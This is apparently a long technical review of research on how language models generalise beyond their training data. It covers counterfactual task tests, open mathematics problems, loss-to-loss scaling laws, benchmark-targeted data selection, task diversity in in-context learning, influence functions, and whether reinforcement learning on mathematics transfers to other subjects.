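In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar tasks with altered rules. One used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and another used a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped. They also checked whether the models understood the new rules, for instance by asking which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). The models usually did better than chance under the altered rules, but consistently worse than under the normal ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the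 models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that only work under the normal rules. People would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too, so a lower score alone doesn't show that a model lacks the general method.

The drop in performance away from the training distribution got smaller on easy problems as models improved. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) found in a small test that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in every number base, even with the letters in the problems replaced by random tokens. Smaller models still had trouble with questions whose premises contradict what they had learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that accuracy fell on such questions from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, even though both had been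 trained with reinforcement learning.

Models with the same score can also fail in different ways. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, with up to ten digits, and let them try each problem 32 times. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. For example, two models would both score 50% on the first attempt if one had an even chance on every problem and the other always solved half of them and never solved the rest. Over 32 attempts, the first would almost certainly solve every problem, while the second would stay at 50%.

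The most pessimistic result comes from a controlled experiment on step-by-step reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter of the string to the end. A model had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step.

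The model got 100% right on combinations of operations from its training data, but only 0.01% right when it had trained on three of the four possible combinations and was tested on the fourth. In another test, the model trained on one order of the operations and was asked to use the reverse order. Its final answers were all correct, but its intermediate steps were all wrong. For example, replacing each letter of APPLE with the one 13 places later in the alphabet gives NCCYR, and then moving the first letter to the end gives CCYRN. Doing the move first gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. The model apparently kept using the order it had learned, and reached the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result.

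Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows

B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ measures how different the two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The bound is useful when Δ is small. When there is no overlap, the bound is at least 2B, which is higher than any possible loss. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out failure far from the training data, but it gives no reason to expect it.

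The study now includes models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, as well as fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and Qwen3 with 14 billion. All showed similar trends, so the small size of the models, which critics have objected to, doesn't seem to be the experiment's main weakness.

The narrowness of the training data is a more serious problem. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to encourage a model to learn a general rule, and Redhardt and colleagues found that success on new combinations depends on training on enough different tasks. Fine-tuning a large model on such narrow data may also make it stick to the patterns in the examples, as happened in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that adding about 15 examples of the new combination per 100,000 quickly fixed the failure. Their results are good evidence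 that scale does not make up for narrow data, but much weaker evidence about a model trained on millions of different tasks.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, models began solving mathematical problems that no one had solved before. OpenAI has been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, and the major results started only when it upgraded to a model with a lower pretraining loss. Pachocki describes seeing one solution after another to questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about.

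A model can't recall a whole proof that nobody has written. A minor problem might have a forgotten solution in an old paper, but this is hard to believe of problems that many specialists have worked on. These results therefore refute the strictest claim about models' limits, that they can only reproduce what is in their training data.

They don't refute the weaker claim that models can only combine methods they have already seen, since a new proof may apply a known technique from one field to a known problem in another. But this claim rules out much less than it seems to, because a long proof can combine known techniques in an enormous number of ways. Much of what human mathematicians do would also count as combining known methods. The claim would predict something only if it specified which combinations models can't produce, such as those that are too long or involve a very rare technique.

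Open problems also measure something different from robustness tests. Accuracy on the line describes how accurate a model is on average, but solving an open problem takes only one correct answer, and a laboratory can make many attempts. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one.

Attempts can also build on one another. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure in which a model works through N steps, a checker accepts or rejects each result, and the model may try each step up to R times. They prove that

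chance of getting every step right ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

where ρ is the highest chance that the checker rejects a try, and α is the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Without checking, it completes the proof about 1% of the time. With a perfect checker and five tries per step, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. If 5% of accepted results are wrong, the guarantee falls to about 36%.

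Mathematics suits this procedure unusually well because software can check formal proofs with almost no errors. A model might therefore solve famous problems and still be unreliable in fields where nobody can check the steps. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports on two people who think this is happening. Andrew Ho, who recently left OpenAI, says models generalise poorly because most economically useful skills barely appear in their training data. His example is complex bioinformatics analyses, in which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time. Ho has an interest in this diagnosis because he is starting a business that sells such data. Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that newer models are becoming more specialised, with gains in code and mathematics but not in simple logic or language quality, though he is only about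 40% confident in this.

### Zahavy's argument about creative leaps

In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models have no mechanism for *abduction*, which is proposing a new explanation. Einstein described this step in a letter as an intuitive jump from experience to the axioms of a theory. Zahavy accepts that models have mastered *induction*, which is finding patterns in examples, and are quickly mastering *deduction*, which is working out what follows from assumptions.

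Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity already predicted almost everything astronomers could measure. Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* explains that a system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would therefore have had little reason to replace it. Einstein found the new theory anyway, with few observations to go on. Zahavy concludes that this took something other than data compression, which is how some researchers explain creativity. In their view, a new theory is valuable because it describes the observations more briefly or predicts them better. Zahavy suggests connecting language models to world models, which are simulations a system can act in, so that the language models can try out imaginary experiments.

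The mathematical results of 2026 are not a direct counterexample, because Zahavy classes formal proof as deduction. But deduction describes checking a proof better than finding one. To find a proof, a mathematician often has to guess that some intermediate statement is true, or invent an object with the right properties, before there is any argument for it. This is at least similar to abduction, although a mathematician can soon find out whether such a guess works, whereas physicists waited years for good evidence of curved spacetime.

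Einstein's jump also built on earlier work. Bernhard Riemann had developed the mathematics of curved spaces, and astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from Newton's predictions. If general relativity still counts as a jump, a system that combines known ideas may be able to make one too. Zahavy could reply that the hard part was seeing that those ideas belonged together, but then the question is which combinations a model can find.

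Other replies question whether the missing ability matters. An online response, *LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To*, attributes the limit to models' lack of physical experience and says they don't need to overcome it. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* argues more generally that making a discovery doesn't require special cognitive capacities. That would let us credit an AI system with a discovery, but it doesn't establish whether language models can produce theories like Einstein's.

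There is still little direct evidence on whether models can produce new scientific ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The ideas from models without step-by-step reasoning clustered in a narrow range. This supports Zahavy's view of those models but doesn't show whether it holds for reasoning models, which might do much better, as they do in arithmetic. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) suggests a more demanding test, which is whether a model can produce a new scientific concept that people can understand once someone explains it, and can then build on.

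## What changes when only the training data changes

Developers usually scale up models and data together, but several research groups have kept the model the same and changed only the text it trained on. Their experiments show that the choice of text has a large effect of its own, and some suggest how it helps a model with new tasks.

### Loss-to-loss laws

A loss-to-loss law predicts a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, fitted such laws to more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Their law is

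L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on datasets x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that scaling could reach on those datasets with the given pretraining text. K sets how strongly the loss above E_x carries over to y, and κ sets how the relationship bends. After subtracting E_x from L_x and E_y from L_y, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. For each combination of design and training text, the researchers first estimated E_x and E_y from ordinary scaling laws, then fitted K and κ to between 200 and 800 checkpoints.

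Dataset x was usually held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Dataset y was either held-out text from another collection or one of ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. On the tests, L_y is the loss on the right answer, given the question.

Here is an example with invented numbers, where κ is 1 and E_x is 2.0 for both training collections:

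| Training text | K | E_y | Test loss when web loss is 3.0 | Test loss when web loss is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Collection B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.15 |

Scaling up a model trained on collection A might lower its web loss from 3.0 to 2.5 and its test loss from 1.80 to 1.40. A model trained on collection B has the same test loss of 1.40 at a web loss of 3.0.

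To find out what determines the line, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with 59 million to 420 million parameters from scratch on three collections: FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of The Pile, which mixes web pages with books, papers and code. Some models used Llama's design, which is a *transformer* like most language models, and others used Mamba, which works quite differently. They also included public models from other developers. They then changed one thing at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old line.

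| What changed | Options | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Vocabularies of about 50,000 or 128,000 tokens | Moderate |
| Design | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Slight |
| Number of parameters | 59 million to 420 million | Almost none |
| Length of text processed at once | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Almost none |
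| Training settings | Learning rates, schedules and others | Almost none |

One change to the training data, removing duplicates from The Pile, made no difference. Models trained on either version lay on the same line, presumably because the two versions have much the same content.

These results suggest that increasing scale moves a model along a line, and that the composition of its training data determines which line. Training on more text from the same collection has a similar effect to adding parameters, since later checkpoints lie further along the same line. This pattern resembles "accuracy on the line" in image models, and it separates the effect of the amount of data from that of its composition more clearly than the usual scaling laws do.

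Moving far along a poor line can improve a model more than switching to a better line, so it doesn't follow that data matters more than scale. The law also doesn't cover how much computation a model needs to reach a given point on its line, which depends on the model's design and training text as well as its size.

The distinction is useful to researchers who compare designs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, which holds that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities. They checked this on two versions of the transformer with up to 134 million parameters, and both followed the same trend on several easy tests. They warn that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so a loss threshold for an emergent ability may not carry over from one training mix to another.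 They also say the correspondence survives a change of tokenizer, which seems too strong given the moderate shifts that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found.

### Limits of the evidence

The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were tiny by current standards. The largest was trained on about 8.4 billion tokens, well over a thousand times fewer than a typical recent model. The researchers think size is unlikely to start mattering in larger models, but they did not test this. All their tests were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to long written answers or to work that takes many steps.

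They also used loss in place of accuracy. Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge or on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, yet the law described its losses on both tests well. A law can therefore fit a model's losses on a task the model can't do. The relationship between loss and accuracy is often irregular, as *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found.

The finding that training methods hardly matter applies only to standard methods. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention an experiment by other researchers in which adding layers gradually during training changed how perplexity translates into accuracy. Because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared whole collections, their results can't show which documents in a collection make its line better or worse.

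### Choosing text that resembles the test

If the training text decides the line, a developer should be able to improve scores on particular tests by choosing suitable text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR:

1. Take more than 14,000 example questions from ten benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and convert each into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists.
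2. Rank the documents by their similarity to each question, and score each document by its best rank for any question.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, and run it over the whole collection, which has trillions of tokens.
4. Keep the highest-scoring text, usually 10% of the tokens, and pretrain a model on it.

The researchers trained over 500 models, using roughly 10^19 to 10^22 operations for each, and estimated how much computation each way of selecting text needs to reach a given average score on the ten benchmarks. BETR needed about a fifth as much as unfiltered text, and 35% to 55% as much as the best existing filters.

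Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain. The researchers used the benchmarks' training questions, not the test questions, to select text. In one of their two web collections, they also removed documents that overlapped with the test questions, and leaving those documents in raised the average score by only 0.2 points. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions.

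The saving in computation varied a lot between benchmarks. With one collection of training text, BETR matched unfiltered text using about a tenth of the computation on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On WinoGrande, which asks what a word such as "it" refers to, BETR needed more than half. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. This is true of scientific facts but not of ordinary uses of "it", which appear in all kinds of text.

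The effect of data is easiest to see when researchers select training text for only one benchmark. Each model below has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens, so they all took the same amount of computation to train.

| Text selected to resemble | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 25.3% | 50.8% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 48.8% | 50.4% |
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 15.6% | 61.5% |
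| All ten benchmarks | 48.9% | 40.4% | 59.9% |

Guessing on MMLU gets 25%. The model trained on MMLU-like text shows that 7 billion parameters are enough to learn the subjects in MMLU. Someone who tested only the model trained on HellaSwag-like text might conclude that they are too few. So the size at which an ability appears can depend heavily on the training text.

Choosing training data to match some benchmarks lowered scores on others. In a longer run of 1.4 trillion tokens, the model trained on data matched to the ten benchmarks averaged 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on data from an existing filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the first model scored 44.2% and the second scored 46.3%. A filter that improves scores on a standard set of benchmarks may therefore make a model worse at tasks outside that set.

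The researchers got better results when they selected text for the 39 benchmarks instead. The model scored 46.4% on those and 65.0% on the original ten, slightly above the existing filter on both. In a smaller experiment, scores on the original ten hardly changed as the number of targeted benchmarks rose from one to five, but improved steadily after that. These results are evidence that varied data helps with tests it wasn't selected for. They are weaker evidence that it helps with new kinds of task, because the 39 language benchmarks probably include tests quite similar to the original ten.

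The best degree of filtering also depends on scale. For one web collection, the researchers estimated the best percentage of tokens to keep as

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations used in training. The formula gives 4% for 10^20 operations and about 22% for 10^23, so a thousand times the computation calls for keeping between five and six times as large a share of the text. These are rough estimates. The researchers tried only four levels of filtering (3%, 10%, 30% and no filtering), and the models behind the fit used no more than about 6 × 10^21 operations.

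The result suggests that small models do best on a narrow selection, while larger ones can learn from noisier and more varied text. Model size seems to matter more here than the length of training, since the best percentage rose much more slowly when the researchers trained a model of the same size for longer. The same 3% selection is the best of the four for a small training run but too narrow for a large one, so a dataset doesn't have a fixed value that one can add to the value of scale.

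A developer might also be unable to filter this heavily, because keeping 10% of one of the collections leaves 630 billion tokens, and recent large models train on more than 15 trillion. The researchers tested only English text and did not check whether the gains last through post-training.

### Predicting the effect of data from small models

Developers can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so they try the candidates on small models first. This works only if a change of data affects small and large models in the same way. To test this, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models ranging from 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and algorithms had selected the other four. The researchers then checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low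 loss on a test also did so for large models.

The results for models with 57 million parameters usually correlated closely with those for the largest models, which had used 175 times as much computation. The correlation could be high even when the small models did no better than guessing, as on HellaSwag. Researchers can therefore use a small model to find out which training text helps with a task, even if the model can't yet do the task.

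The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, particularly for the smallest models, which were trained with 370 times less computation than the largest. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select training text for a large one. The selected text worked better than random text at every size they tried, but the gain began to shrink once the small model used only about a quarter of the large model's training computation.

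Ten very different datasets are also a fairly easy test. Developers often have to choose between two versions of the same collection, which differ less. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web collection called DCLM and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original produced the better model at one *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A slightly higher learning rate reversed the result.

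They explain this with a single training step, which changes the test loss by approximately

reduction in loss ≈ aη − bη²

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the step computed from the training text agrees with the step that would help on the test, and b measures the harm from stepping too far. Suppose one dataset has a = 10 and b = 50, and a second has a = 8 and b = 20. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss by 0.095 and the second by 0.078. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reductions are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second dataset looks better.

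Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing data with a very low learning rate, which makes the bη² term negligible. They ranked 23 datasets this way with the small model and compared the result with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model, whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was above 0.95, far higher than with a standard learning rate.

Good training settings are harder to find for small models. When Lourie and colleagues chose settings at random, 7.9% came close to the best possible loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. A dataset can therefore look bad in a small experiment just because the settings didn't suit it.

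These studies partly conflict with the results on filtering. If small models always ranked datasets in the same order as large ones, the best percentage of text to keep would be the same at every scale. Perhaps experiments on small models are good for identifying useful sources, but overstate how well a narrow selection would work for a large model. The studies also used different measures, accuracy for filtering and loss for the other two.

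### How many tasks are enough

A model gets better at a task when its training text resembles that task. It is less obvious how training data could help with a task it doesn't contain. Researchers have studied this with artificial tasks, because they can count exactly how many a model has trained on.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the prompt. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and a result, calculated by multiplying each number by its weight, adding the products and then adding some random noise. The model had to predict the result for each new set of numbers. The researchers trained it on a fixed collection of tasks, then tested it on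 tasks with new weights.

A model can approach this in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks and use whichever ones best fit the examples, or it can work out the weights from the examples with a general method called *ridge regression*. The difference is easy to see with a single weight. Suppose a model has trained only on weights of 1, 2 and 5, and the prompt shows that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6. The true weight is 3. A model that relies on memorised tasks will choose 2, the closest fit, and predict that 4 gives 8. Ridge regression estimates the weight as

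w = (sum of input × result) / (sum of input² + noise variance)

With a noise variance of 0.25, as in the experiments, this is 15/5.25, or about 2.86. The prediction for 4 is then 11.4, close to the correct answer of 12.

Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they had memorised those tasks, and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks increased, the models' predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, more examples brought the models closer to ridge regression. Over a wide range below it, more examples made them rely more on memorised tasks and do worse on new ones.

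More data can reduce cross-task generalisation if it isn't diverse enough. A larger model doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. A smaller version of the model needed only between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks to pass the threshold, perhaps because it had less room to memorise them. But making the larger model wider did not raise its threshold further.

Above the threshold, the model also stopped matching its training distribution as closely as it could. Relying on memorised tasks would have given a lower training loss, because every training example came from one of those tasks. The general method did slightly worse on those tasks but much better on new ones.

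The number of tasks needed also grew slowly. It roughly doubled when the number of weights rose from 8 to 16, and doubled again at 32, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. A model can therefore learn the general method from a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues found something similar for new combinations of modules.

One could object that these aren't really new tasks, because they are all linear regression with different weights. On that view, the experiment tests generalisation within a single task. The result is also hard to apply to language, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them. The experiment still shows that the amount of data and its diversity can have opposite effects.

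### Matching training tasks to new ones

The number of training tasks matters less if they are the wrong ones. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for the error on new tasks in a simplified model that also learns linear regression from a prompt. One part of the error depends on the match between training and test tasks. When both vary in the same basic ways, this part is

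mismatch error = (t₁k₁ + t₂k₂ + … + t_d k_d)/d

Here d is the number of weights, t₁ is how much the first weight varies among the test tasks, and k₁ is how poorly training has prepared the model for that variation. The more a weight varies among the training tasks, the lower its k. The values of k also depend on the number of training tasks, the length of the prompts and the noise.

Suppose there are two weights, with k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.8. If the test tasks vary mostly in the first weight, with t₁ = 1.5 and t₂ = 0.5, the mismatch error is 0.35. If they vary mostly in the second, with t₁ = 0.5 and t₂ = 1.5, the mismatch error is 0.65, even though the model and its training are the same.

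The researchers derived the formula for a very simple model, but it also worked for a small transformer. Across different sets of test tasks, the rank correlation between the predicted mismatch and the transformer's error was 0.99. The correlation was only 0.39 for a common similarity measure that ignores how much the model could learn from a limited number of tasks.

According to the formula, more training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks vary mainly in ways that the training tasks don't. When there are few training tasks, concentrating on the main ways in which the test tasks vary can work better than training on exactly the test distribution, because the model learns those well instead of learning everything badly. This advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The advantage of narrow text for small language models may have a similar cause, but nobody has shown that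 the formula applies to them.

### Documents that teach a procedure

Web text isn't sorted into tasks, so it is hard to tell which documents help a real language model answer a question. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined this in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers estimated how much each of 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining text influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

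The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do millions of times. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an *influence function*:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and L(x) is the model's loss on document x. ∇ is how a quantity changes as each parameter changes, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A document has high influence if giving it more weight in training would move the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

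For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. The researchers found it among the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in less influential documents.

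The most influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. The same documents tended to influence many questions of one type, whatever the numbers. Factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another, and so did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

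This helps explain how a model can solve a problem whose answer isn't in its training text. It also makes "the answer was in the training data" a less useful objection, because the data may contain the method without the answer. But the documents that influenced slope questions mostly didn't influence arithmetic questions. The generalisation is largely within tasks, although a model that learns from code how to answer a question in English has transferred something between formats.

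The method has several weaknesses. Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. They also ignored fine-tuning, considered only some of each model's parameters, and studied three simple kinds of mathematics. In one check, they removed influential examples from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. They did not repeat this with the pretraining data, although that would be the most direct test.

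Other researchers have tested the idea from the opposite direction, by adding data that contains little besides procedures. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the results of the second in several domains. The type of procedure seems to matter, since *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular reasoning abilities.

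## Whether training on some tasks improves others

Developers also train models on practice problems, and this has greatly raised the scores of recent models while their pretraining loss stayed almost the same. This counts as cross-task generalisation only if practice on one kind of problem helps with others.

### Higher scores at the same loss

Much of this practice is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A widely used method is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO:

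1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25, and the advantage is about 1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

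None of this can change the pretraining loss, because developers measure it on the base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point in reply to OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss to pace AI development. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The table combines his figures, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, with scores from Epoch AI's public version of the same capability index.

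| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so their models' losses aren't comparable.

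GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 12 points less on Anthropic's index. Loss is still relevant. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither is a reasoning model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper one.

Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap between GPT-4o and o3, because o3 also reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation during use all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Equal losses also don't prove that two models had the same pretraining. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the Chinese company built its reasoning model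 R1 on the same base model as V3. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7.

The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts models and questions on one scale. Epoch AI gives the formula for a related index of mathematics:

chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%. Fitting all the results together gives each model an ability score, even if the models were run on different tests. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Anthropic's version mixes internal and public benchmarks,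 according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Epoch AI says its index is concentrated in programming and mathematics. A model could therefore gain 20 points mainly by improving in those two subjects, and its overall score would not show whether it had improved in anything else.

### The same task under new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples. Both methods started from the same 11-billion-parameter version of Llama and used the same amount of computation. One task was to use the values of four playing cards to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model answered with compass directions such as "north" in training, but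 had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test.

| Test under the new rule | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes. The model could probably still tell directions when its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, since writing "north" when the rules called for "left" would be enough to make nearly every step wrong. Reinforcement learning avoided that failure, but it added only about three points on the card game.

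Reinforcement learning also required some fine-tuning beforehand. When Chu and colleagues skipped this step in the card game, every run failed because the model rambled and the checker could not score its answers. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the new rule if they had fine-tuned the model for too long. The experiment is good evidence about out-of-distribution performance, but the same card game with a different value for the king is hardly a new task.

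Supervised fine-tuning may generalise worse than reinforcement learning partly because of the examples used. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. The reinforcement learning method GRPO does some filtering automatically, since problems the model always or never solves have no effect on training.

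### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between subjects more directly. They first evaluated over 20 public reasoning models and found that most that did well at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than fine-tuned ones, regardless of size or design. But these models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment.

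Researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems alone. One learned from correct solutions written by a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward for right answers.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
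| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

This is some of the best evidence that practice in one subject can help with others. The second copy gained almost 11 points on programming, although its practice included no programming problems. Fine-tuning produced similar gains in mathematics but made the model much worse at following instructions.

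Some of these gains probably came from learning how to answer. The base model scored only about 10% on planning and on conversation, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the required form. Qwen3's pretraining text included plenty of code and science, and practice in mathematics could have helped the model use that knowledge by teaching it to reason in steps and finish with a clear answer. The small gain on medical exams, which mostly test factual knowledge, fits this explanation.

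Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in an index:

transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests)/(average relative gain in mathematics)

If mathematics scores rose by 50% of their starting value and other scores by 10%, the index would be 20. The trained model's index for other kinds of reasoning was much higher, at 79.6. However, the individual scores are a better guide to how broadly the training transferred, because a low starting score inflates relative gains. Planning rose to about six times its starting score, and that one test accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total relative gain on the four tests in its group.

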